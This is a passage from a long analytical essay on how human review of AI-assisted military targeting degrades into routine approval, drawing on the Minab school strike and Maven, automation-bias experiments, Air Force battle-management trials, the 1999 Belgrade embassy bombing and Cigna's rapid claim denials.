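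A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. The first claim is consistent with what people familiar with its contracts said. The second depends on what "at fault" means, because software can rank a target correctly, as promised, and still lead to a missile strike on a school if the underlying record is wrong.

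After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools look for reasons to rule a target out and for errors or contradictions that "human review may have missed". The person said the tools had already caught some anomalies, but gave no number or rate of false alarms. The new tools do roughly what some of Centcom's staff had wrongly believed Maven was already doing. Their addition suggests that Palantir or its customer thought such a check was possible and worth having, though it doesn't make Palantir responsible for the strike. It also supports Albergotti's point that software could have helped prevent the error.

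The early and late accounts differ less than they seemed from the headlines. People created the record and failed to correct it, and one of them put the correction where planners would not find it. None of that required AI, and the former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. The dispute is about what happened afterwards, when staff entered the record into Maven, received it back as a priority target, and prepared the list in minutes.

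Without the software, staff would have spent hours building the list by hand from the same database. They would probably have listed the same site unless one of them had looked at a recent image, so slower work alone would not have saved the school. But staff who knew that no person or program was checking for stale records might have checked some themselves, and a slower process would have forced commanders to strike fewer targets on the first day. The evidence best supports the view that skipping the re-vetting mattered most, and that Maven made it easier to skip by speeding up the steps around it and giving some staff the false impression that the software was handling it.

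The role of language models is even less certain. The Washington Post reported that the American version of Maven relies partly on Anthropic's model Claude, and that Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked targets by importance while the military planned the war. But the New York Times reported that Centcom officers created the coordinates for Minab. Albergotti describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents. None of the accounts links Claude to the handling of the Minab record. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

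### An unreleased report

Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and by 11 March a preliminary investigation had reached the same conclusion. On 9 March President Trump had suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles, although Iran has no Tomahawks. In July he said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

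The Pentagon assigned a general from outside Centcom to investigate. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the findings to Centcom in April, according to a second CNN report from July, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. An American official told CNN that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

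Centcom had also not ordered the third and final stage of the standard damage assessment that follows a strike. The first two stages, completed within a week, established that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said that this stage had not begun by early July and that its absence after so notable a strike was unprecedented. One source called the omission "damage control", recalling that a DIA assessment a year earlier had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and that the agency's director had lost his job. The American official said instead that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

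According to the same sources, Centcom gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, although the information could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes. Staff who build target lists may therefore have learned more about Minab from the press than from their own headquarters.

In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story republished by The Straits Times. Draft defence bills in the House and Senate contained provisions to force its release. Centcom held a symposium that month on reducing civilian harm, and a UN fact-finding mission had by then found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war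 crime, Hindustan Times reports.

No public report came out before the elections, and the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike, according to an article in *The Atlantic* that the Russian news site 72news summarised on 22 November. Every step described above, from the 2019 note to the bypassed warnings, therefore rests on satellite images or anonymous sources. Democrats take control of Congress in January and are preparing wide-ranging investigations of how the administration has handled the war, according to Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six*.

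## What can a person check in a few seconds?

A reviewer who spent five seconds on a recent satellite picture of the Minab site would have seen a building, as the file listed. With a minute, the reviewer might have noticed the painted walls and the football pitch. The business listing that named the school was not in the picture, so looking longer would not have revealed it. Whether a few seconds is enough depends on how fast a person can take in the evidence on the screen and on whether the necessary evidence is there at all.

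### How accuracy grows with time

People who answer faster make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A standard model treats looking as collecting small samples. Each second gives the reviewer a little real evidence and a little noise, such as a shadow that resembles a gun barrel. The evidence always points the same way, so it grows in proportion to the time spent. The noise is random and partly cancels out, so it grows only with the square root of the time. A reviewer who looks four times as long therefore has four times the evidence and twice the noise.

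That ratio of evidence to noise is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart. Suppose each target leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion that it is wrong. The average suspicion is higher for wrong targets than for right ones, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely suspicion varies within each group. At a d′ of 0 the reviewer can only guess. If the evidence builds up steadily:

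d′ = k × √(viewing time)

Here k depends on how clear the picture is and how skilled the reviewer is. If half the targets are wrong and the reviewer has no bias toward approving or rejecting them, the share of correct answers is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below d′ ÷ 2 standard deviations above the mean.

| Viewing time | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 60% |
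| 20 seconds | 1 | 69% |
| 80 seconds | 2 | 84% |
| 320 seconds | 4 | 98% |

The d′ of 0.5 at five seconds is an assumption, meant to represent a fairly hard picture, and the other values follow from it. On the same assumption, a lone reviewer handling a thousand items an hour has 3.6 seconds for each and would be right 58 per cent of the time. A team of twenty working at the same overall rate has 72 person-seconds per item, which would give 83 per cent if one person could use all of them.

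An easy picture has a much larger k. A viewer might reach a d′ of 3, or about 93 per cent correct, within two seconds of seeing a tank in open desert, and another minute would add little. So five seconds is not always too short.

d′ also stops growing once the reviewer has taken in everything in the picture. Some mistakes don't show on the screen at all, and for those d′ stays at 0 however long the reviewer looks. If half of the wrong targets show a visible sign of the mistake and the reviewer catches 84 per cent of those, the reviewer catches 42 per cent of all the wrong targets. Unlimited time on the same screen would raise that to 50 per cent at most.

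### Time limits and a machine's advice

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested the effect of a time limit by asking 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-ray pictures of bags. One group had 5 seconds per picture and the other had 10. In half of the trials, software first predicted whether the bag held a weapon, and it was right 85 per cent of the time. The participants used the mouse to move a small window over a greyed-out picture, so the researchers could measure how much of it each person had inspected.

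People given 10 seconds were right 90.4 per cent of the time, and people given 5 seconds were right 83.7 per cent of the time. Their sensitivity, on a measure closely related to d′, was 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5. The ratio is 1.43, almost exactly the square root of 2, which the model predicts when the time doubles. The match is partly luck, because people usually answered before the limit. Correct answers took 4.8 seconds on average in the 10-second group and 3.2 in the 5-second group, and the model would predict a ratio of only 1.22 from those times.

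The time limit mainly made people miss weapons. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags that held one and by 4 points on bags that did not, partly because the researchers counted a late answer as "no weapon". Someone who finds a gun can stop looking, but someone who wants to declare a bag safe has to search all of it, and people cut those searches short under the time limit. Approving a target after looking for reasons against it is like declaring a bag safe, so it is the kind of decision that haste harms most.

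Hurried people also looked where they expected to find something. Seventy per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the picture. With 10 seconds, people found weapons equally well in any position, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 points less accurate when the weapon was outside that quarter. A hurried reviewer may similarly catch familiar kinds of mistake but miss unfamiliar ones.

People were right 86.3 per cent of the time with the software's advice and 88.3 per cent without it, so the software did not help. They did not rely on it more under the shorter time limit. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to rely on it because the task was not very difficult and the software was only moderately reliable. They also note that earlier experiments put people under much stronger time pressure.

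Some of those experiments did find more reliance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looked for targets in a simulated drone task, and those with less time depended more on the software's advice. This improved their results when the software was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result from Rice and Keller in 2009. With enough time, people tended to ignore very reliable software and did worse than the software would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did at least as well as the software alone. That paper's title suggests that the advantage has limits.

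There is a serious argument for quick approvals when the software is better than the person, because a reviewer with time to second-guess it may add mistakes. But in the 2024 tests Maven scored 60 per cent and the analysts scored 84. Even with excellent software, a person who always follows it lets through all of its mistakes, so their approval is no longer a check.

Two other experiments used tasks closer to military work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions, with tighter deadlines towards the end. Under the tighter deadlines, people used the software significantly more often, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) found that people in an air traffic control simulation who received advice were more accurate than unaided people when the advice was right and made more errors when it was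 wrong, so wrong advice led them to mistakes they would have avoided on their own.

Whether the software's advice comes before or after a person looks at the picture may matter as much as the time allowed. In two more luggage experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each picture. When the advice came before they looked, the shorter limit made their decisions worse with or without the advice. When it came after they had looked, the shorter limit harmed only the people working without software. Time pressure did not improve the results in either case, and people with software mostly did worse than the software alone. In a system like Maven, the advice comes first, because the yellow box is already on the picture when the analyst opens it.

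*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a drawing showed a friendly or hostile aircraft, based on the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same test.

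In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. In a statistical model of only the trials where the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. This is the best evidence that soldiers can resist bad advice within seconds. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the public's 52 per cent. The cadets took the test in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and the public in 2022.

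The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The label didn't indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers chose that at random. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless regard the difference as a sign of well-placed trust. An officer told that a targeting system has passed its tests is in a similar position to the cadets, unless also told how it performed on targets like the one on the screen.

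People can also be wrong to distrust a system. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Their own experiment cannot show whether time pressure makes people trust a system too much or too little, because its harder rounds both shortened the time limit and hid details.

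### Why rare mistakes get through

The figures of 60, 69 and 84 per cent assume that half the targets are wrong. When most are right, a reviewer who wants to be correct as often as possible should demand stronger evidence before rejecting one. The effect on the share of wrong targets that the reviewer approves is large:

| Share of targets that are wrong | Wrong targets approved after 20 seconds (d′ of 1) | Wrong targets approved after 80 seconds (d′ of 2) |
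|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 10% | 96% | 54% |
| 1% | Almost 100% | 90% |

These calculations assume an ideal reviewer, who is neither lazy nor tired. If that reviewer has 20 seconds per target and one target in ten is wrong, approving nearly every target gives the most correct decisions. Someone who approved every target without looking would be right 90 per cent of the time. A headquarters that judges its reviewers by how often they are right therefore rewards them for approving targets.

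A reviewer can offset the tendency to approve by treating a wrong approval as worse than a wrong rejection. If one target in ten is wrong, counting a wrong approval as nine times worse cancels that tendency exactly. With 80 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, the reviewer then rejects 84 of the 100 wrong ones but also 143 of the 900 right ones. Most of the rejections are mistakes, and a commander short of targets will probably hear about those first.

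Real people show the same tendency, though less strongly than the ideal reviewer. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Mistakes are similarly rare in software that is usually right. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more errors of automation bias with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So when the software improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but the person checking it catches a smaller share of them.

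Attention also declines over long sessions of similar cases. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals by having people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The share they noticed fell by roughly 10 to 15 per cent after about half an hour. They had almost nothing to do between signals, whereas targeting staff have more varied work, so the size of the decline may differ. The luggage experiment lasted about an hour and the cadets' test about 12 minutes, so neither is a good guide to performance at the end of an eight-hour shift.

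A reviewer who rarely sees a mistake also gets little practice at catching one. At 80 seconds each, a person checks 45 targets an hour. If 1 per cent are wrong, a wrong target comes up about every two hours and 13 minutes. The ideal reviewer in the table approves 90 per cent of these wrong targets, and so would reject one about once in 23 hours of work, or every third shift. Someone could add known mistakes to the queue to keep reviewers alert and measure what they miss, as long as the false targets could never reach a weapon.

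### People against software in the Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software on planning, a later step in the kill chain. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in which companies write software and test it with battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In DASH 2, for instance, the crew had to propose ways of attacking targets that someone had already identified. The experiments therefore measure how long it takes to come up with options, but provide little evidence of how long it takes to find a mistake in one.

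Executive Gov reports that in the first experiment of 2025, battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made. Practice may account for some of the gain, since the software came second.

The second experiment, held that July, concerned the choice of weapon. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software was 400 times faster per option.

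The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with that of people. It adds that in one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Claude was more cautious, saying that the options weren't necessarily workable. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a heat-seeking weapon proposed for a cloudy day. To catch that mistake, a reviewer has to know about the weapon's sensor and the weather as well as the weapon and the target, and a reviewer shown ten options that look sensible has little reason to check either.

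Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. An officer who spent five seconds on each solution would need more than eight hours to review one program's output from that hour. In practice, the officer would look at only a few, selected by whatever method ranks the list.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, software took less than a minute to generate plans and people took about 19 minutes, according to the Air Force's own report, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The best program's plans were rated 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent for the people's. The Air Force did the scoring and has not explained the criteria.

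Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports several caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the experiments. The organisers deliberately took people out of their usual work, gave them an hour and put them under stress. The people and the programs both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, parts of which the people forgot. The company with the best score had reformatted all the data beforehand so that its program could read it. Writing such plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an order. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several programs, while the 48 per cent figure is for people in general.

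Even so, the result is evidence that software can beat hurried people at combining a lot of unfamiliar information. Such software also creates the conditions in which people miss mistakes. If 3 per cent of the best program's options are bad, independently of one another, about one in four lists of ten options contains a bad one. Mistakes would then be rare and, judging by the second experiment, subtle. None of these accounts of the 2025 experiments includes how long an officer took to check an option or how many bad options the officers caught.

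A larger experiment in May 2026 joined three programs into one chain that identified objects, matched weapons or other means to them and proposed plans. One battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time, or about 10 to 12 minutes each. This figure is more useful than the eight seconds because it includes the people's work, but it is one participant's impression. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was not finished.

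The Air Force could fill the gap by counting how many planted errors crews catch in its DASH experiments. This would be a modest addition, since its 711th Human Performance Wing already collects data on the crews. Based on the wing's workload figures from the latest DASH, Elizabeth Frost, who ran the experiment for the Air Force's research laboratory, said that crews set priorities "under intense time pressure" (Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

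### Confirming what is shown and verifying what is claimed

Almost all the experiments on how people judge a machine's advice asked them to confirm something they could see, such as whether a bag held a gun or a wing was tapered. In the harder rounds of the cadets' test, the researchers hid one of the three features completely. They left those rounds out when they measured automation bias, because nobody could have checked the advice by looking. That was sound experimental practice, but people who review targets often have to judge advice they can't check by looking.

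Confirming means checking that a picture or file matches its label, such as that the yellow box surrounds a lorry or that two photographs show the same face. The evidence is on the screen, so the square-root model applies and a few seconds may be enough. Verifying means checking whether a claim about the world is true, such as that this man is a fighter or that this building is still a barracks. Even a perfect match between two photographs shows only who the man is, not whether he fights. The check that officers reported in Gaza was a confirmation, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect.

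Some targets, such as missile launchers, are military objects whoever owns them, so once a reviewer has correctly recognised one, the main remaining question is who is nearby. A house or a warehouse becomes a target only because of how someone uses it, and a man in ordinary clothes only because of what he does. To confirm these targets, a reviewer needs sources beyond the first picture. The times below are rough assumptions for a well-equipped headquarters, since actual times depend on access, staffing and luck.

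| Claim | Source that could contradict it | Assumed time to consult it |
|---|---|---|
| The building is still a barracks | Recent and older satellite images side by side | 5 to 10 minutes, or hours to days if a satellite has to take a new one |
| The building is still a barracks | Public maps, business listings and social media | 5 to 15 minutes |
| The building is still a barracks | No-strike list and analysts' notes in other databases | Under a minute if the systems are linked, up to an hour if not |
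| The building is still a barracks | Drone video of who comes and goes | Hours to days |
| The man is a fighter | The original recording behind a translated message, with a linguist | 10 to 30 minutes |
| The man is a fighter | Phone and location history, to see who was really using the phone | 30 minutes to several hours |
| The man is a fighter | A second informant or another agency's file | Hours to days |

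At Minab, the check in either of the first two rows would probably have been enough, so fifteen minutes of checking might have saved the school. People are harder to verify than buildings because membership of an armed group is rarely visible from above. Even the fastest source on a person takes ten minutes to check, and it may settle only one point, such as whether the translation was right.

Going to a second source does something that a longer look cannot. If two sources make their mistakes independently, their sensitivities combine:

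Combined d′ = √(first d′² + second d′²)

If a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 1 after 20 seconds with the file, and comparing old and new images provides an independent d′ of 3, the combined d′ is 3.2, which raises accuracy from about 69 to 94 per cent. A second source that only repeats the first, as when two agencies copy the same old record, adds no accuracy but may make the reviewer much more certain.

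An analyst can compare the images a week before the final review and put both in the file with the date of the check. The final reviewer then needs only seconds to check that the comparison is marked as done and that the date is recent. But a ticked box looks the same whether the analyst spent ten minutes on the images or none, so the final reviewer would have to open some of the files to find out.

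## How do organisations turn review into routine approval?

An analyst who ticks the box without comparing the images may be careless. If most analysts in a headquarters do the same, the cause is probably how the headquarters sets goals, staffs checks and treats people who object. Managers can cause rubber-stamping without ordering or wanting it.

Review can become routine approval without AI or even much speed. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing several people inside. The wrong building had passed every check. Three days later, officials told reporters that NATO had struck about 270 targets so far, according to USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*. That is fewer than six new targets a day, whereas American forces reported a thousand on the first day of the war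 on Iran.

### Counting targets

NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo. Its leaders expected the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, to give in quickly and had only 169 targets on file, but he held out. Aircrews were soon "bouncing rubble", their term for hitting the same fixed targets again. Such strikes made up as much as 80 per cent of the total by the end of the first month, according to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study by RAND, an American research institute that often works for the armed forces.

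General Wesley Clark, the American commander of NATO's forces, was himself under pressure to produce targets. *Wesley Clark's War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites his recollection that General Henry Shelton, the most senior American officer, asked him, "Wes, how soon are you going to get me your Phase II targets?" Clark in turn pressed planners for 2,000 suggested targets, but the file had reached just over 976 by the end of the war. RAND cautions that these were nominations, and that getting each one approved remained slow to the end.

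Clark's goal of 2,000 targets in Yugoslavia gave staff a reason to nominate doubtful sites, because the number of military targets there did not depend on how many he wanted, and nobody got credit for leaving out a bad one. The same bias affected the databases. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that intelligence agencies build them "to catalog targets not non-targets", and that staff regarded keeping them current as unrewarding. Israeli officers who described constant demands for more targets in Gaza worked under a similar measure of success.

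RAND attributes the mistaken bombing of the embassy "in considerable part" to the push for 2,000 targets. It says that in the scramble for targets, the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, which had no particular expertise in targeting or Yugoslavia, submitted the agency's first target nomination of the war.

The other evidence is less clear. According to FAIR, an American media-watch group, a New York Times investigation from April 2000 found that the division had nominated the target itself, apparently without a request from NATO or the Pentagon. Tenet said that officers began considering the target in March, so the idea may date from the start of the scramble or earlier. He also promised not to hide behind "stretched resources or time pressures", but that doesn't mean pressure had no effect.

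An office can respond to pressure without an order. If everyone knows that the commander wants 2,000 targets, a unit that has never proposed one may decide to help, and the people who receive the proposal have little reason to reject it. This pressure plausibly explains why the nomination was made and why it moved forward so easily, but not why an officer picked the wrong building.

### How a guess became a fact

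The division wanted to strike the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an arms agency, and had the correct street address. The fullest official account of what happened next is the testimony of Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). An officer looked for the address on three maps, but none marked the agency's building. He then estimated its position with a method the US military teaches for finding distant points on land, which gives only an approximate location. He chose a building about 300 metres from the right one.

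The nomination went through three review meetings at the CIA, and nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The CIA sent the file on with no caution about the location, so reviewers at the US command for Europe and on the Joint Staff in Washington assumed it was accurate.

The database check was circular. It compared the coordinates on the target sheet with coordinates that a government imagery analyst had entered in the database, and they matched. Staff also checked for sensitive buildings nearby and found none, because every database still listed the embassy at its old address about four miles away, which it had left in 1996.

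The nomination went through three meetings, two headquarters and a database, and no one at any stage asked for the evidence behind the location. The reviewers all saw the same misleading picture, and each approval gave the next reviewer more reason to trust the file. According to FAIR's description of the Times account, the analyst had also filled in a standard targeting form, which made the proposal look more advanced than it was.

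American officials had visited the Chinese embassy at its new address, and some CIA employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted them. The American explanation to China, reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015), lists this among the failures. The CIA's Balkan specialists followed the electronic discussion of the target but did not join in. According to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), they had no knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake. The memo dates from two weeks after the bombing, when every office had a reason to play down its part. It still describes a familiar situation, in which people see a decision being made and assume that those responsible have checked it.

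Some of NATO's reviewers actively challenged targets. The Dutch government refused to let NATO bomb Milosevic's presidential palace because it contained a Rembrandt, and France opposed several proposed strikes. But France's chief of defence staff told the Times that he had not objected to the embassy target because he had been told it was an arms store. These governments judged whether NATO should bomb a certain kind of target, but relied on others to identify the building.

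Unnamed NATO officers told the London Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken that the United States bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying Yugoslav army radio signals. If they were right, the case would show nothing about review. But the Times found no evidence for their claim, and RAND thinks that Washington could not have kept such a plan secret. The official account that the bombing was a mistake is more likely, partly because it is so embarrassing to the agencies that gave it.

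### One signature for fifty claims

Estimates of how long reviewers spend on each target in war usually rely on memory, but an American health insurer kept records of its reviewers' time. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna had made this review very quick. Software compared each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. If the patient's illness was not on the list, the software marked the claim for refusal and a doctor signed.

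According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took 10 seconds. That is 0.2 seconds a claim, a sixth of the documented average. The doctor may have been faster than most or may have exaggerated. Either way, the gap is a good reason to prefer logs to recollections when measuring review times, including in Gaza.

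Here, a doctor who accepts the software's proposal denies the patient's claim. The doctors did not see patient records, and two of them said the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender, so spending longer on each claim would have told them little more.

Cigna's lawyers gave the blanket permission. A former executive who helped devise the system said its designers thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone" and sent it to the legal department, which approved it. Abraham's sources described a similar sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Once such permission exists, a reviewer who checks carefully is no safer from blame than one who doesn't, and will be slower. Cigna's doctors could see how much slower from a monthly company spreadsheet showing how many of these cases each had handled.

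Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, defended it by saying that it identified claims for unneeded or even harmful care, which Cigna had a right to refuse. If a rule is sound, a doctor may not need to review each use of it, but someone then has to check the rule itself. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. They warned in a presentation of "a negative customer experience". ProPublica's account includes no estimate of how many of those patients would have needed the test.

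Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that describing it as a way to reject claims without examining them was "incorrect". It also said the reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. A former executive, Ron Howrigon, found the explanation implausible because Cigna had previously paid these claims.

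Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. A US House committee asked Cigna for its legal analyses of the system. The Hospitalist reported that two members of Cigna's health plans sued in federal court in California, arguing that the company had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

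### Fewer people for the same work

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals took the doctors 100 hours. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney said that individual review would mean hiring many more doctors and was "not efficient". For a bill of a few hundred dollars he may have been right, since reviewing a claim could cost more than paying it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a strike, because a wrong approval does far more harm than spending longer on the review.

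An organisation can end up checking less without deciding to, either by cutting reviewers or by letting the work grow without adding any. The reviewers then have to spend less time on each item. The work grew at the software company whose reviewers' load doubled, while the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams were cut before Minab.

In the Kosovo war, target reviewers may have faced both a loss of experienced staff and a heavier workload. In 1996 the Clinton administration merged the CIA's centre for interpreting photographs into a new Pentagon mapping agency, and many of the centre's most experienced analysts quit in protest. RAND reports that some people blamed this loss for the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but it doesn't endorse the claim. At a summit on 23 April 1999, two weeks before the embassy strike, NATO's leaders widened the range of targets, and the alliance went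 from bombing for eight hours a day to bombing around the clock, according to Human Rights Watch.

The savings from cutting reviewers show up in the budget immediately, but the mistakes those reviewers would have caught may never be discovered. A commander or an executive can therefore believe that a smaller team is doing the same job.

### Accept, accept, accept

Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that the artillery targeter who described his work with Maven as "accept, accept, accept" was sceptical of the software at first and then came round to it. He ended up clicking through potential targets as they appeared, with little indication of why the software had picked them.

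Nobody had to order him to do this. Each time the software was right, he had more reason to expect it to be right again, and pressing a button was the quickest way to agree. The screen didn't show the evidence for each detection, which might have helped him notice a weak one, so he could only compare the label with the picture or trust the label. Manson concludes more broadly that the process has become so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check.

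This is one soldier's experience, retold by a journalist. It doesn't show how many targets he accepted, how long he took or how many were wrong. If the software was marking tanks in open country, he may have been right to trust it. There may also have been several checks after his, though in the Belgrade case later reviewers relied on the earlier ones.

Review can also become routine approval when rejecting a target takes more work than accepting it. On a hypothetical screen, accepting a target takes two seconds, while rejecting one takes 40 because the reviewer must choose a reason from a menu and type an explanation. In a batch of 1,000 with 100 wrong targets, a perfect reviewer would need 30 minutes to accept the 900 good ones and about 67 minutes to reject the others. Someone working to an hourly goal would learn to reject only the worst errors.

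Designers can have good intentions when they make a detection take more steps to reject than to accept. Engineers want to know why a user rejected a detection because the reason helps them improve the model, while an acceptance seems to need no explanation. No public description of Maven gives the number of steps for each choice, so it is unclear whether its screens have this problem. Cigna's system did make it easy to agree, because a doctor could sign 50 refusals at once. To pay one of those claims, the doctor would presumably have had to take it out of the batch and open the patient's file.

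### Who has to prove it

One intelligence officer noticed that something was wrong with the Belgrade target, although checking targets was not his job. He had heard about the nomination by chance and remembered seeing, some years earlier, that the arms agency's headquarters was a block away. According to the Times account, eight days before the strike he telephoned an official at the mapping agency, who tried but failed to bring the two officers together. The agency then sent him six more images, which convinced him that the building was not the headquarters.

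On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer at the Naples task force handling the target and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. He then left for two days of training without passing on what he had since found out. He didn't know the building was already on the strike list. When he came back on Friday 7 May, he learned the strike would take place that night. He reached another officer in Naples, but the aircraft was already on its way. Tenet said recollections of the call differ. The officers in Europe thought the caller meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the same agency.

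According to the Times account, military officials later said that he had not made his doubts seem serious enough for them to drop the target. By then he had gathered more evidence about the building than the officer who first proposed the target. That officer had needed only an address, some maps and a form. If approval is the normal outcome, the person who objects has to supply the proof, and he had to persuade strangers in another country, by telephone, that their file was wrong.

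Some burden on objectors is reasonable. If every doubt could stop a strike, mobile launchers would be gone before staff settled the matter, and NATO's target list was already moving slowly. But an arms agency's headquarters could not move. According to FAIR's summary, NATO never bombed the real headquarters, so a delay of a few days would probably have done very little harm.

Cigna's patients faced the same imbalance. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that his own doctor had ordered, and it confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, a decision that took about a second if the Cigna doctor responsible worked at the average speed. Van Terheyden appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no previous deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

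### Warnings that change nothing

At Minab, the warnings reportedly did reach senior commanders, who set them aside to keep targets coming. Commanders may need the power to do this, because some targets are worth the risk of acting on an old record. But they are also under the most pressure to deliver, and one waiver can cover hundreds of targets with little consideration of each.

CIA director George Tenet said that nobody had passed the warnings to the senior managers who might have stopped the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. RAND reports that staff at the US command for Europe also had doubts about the target, and that these never went up the chain either. An organisation can make a warning ineffective by letting a busy superior waive it or by giving no one responsibility for passing it on.

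General warnings are even easier to ignore. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reported that Tenet, the head of American intelligence, had written a secret paper in March 1999, two months before the bombing. One of his main concerns was the state of the databases the military relied on. He wanted the agencies to keep them ready every day instead of updating them in a crisis. The warning was correct, but it was not about any particular target, so it gave nobody looking at the embassy's file a reason to stop.

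### Mistakes that nobody reports back

Reviewers can learn from a wrong approval only if somebody tells them about it. For the first half of the Kosovo war, the team that sent aircraft after newly found vehicles had no way to record what its strikes had achieved. RAND reports that an officer who later studied the operation found that the team often sent crews to attack things NATO had already destroyed. Those strikes were wasteful, not unlawful, but a team that doesn't know whether it hit a tank is even less likely to know whether it mistook a tractor for one.

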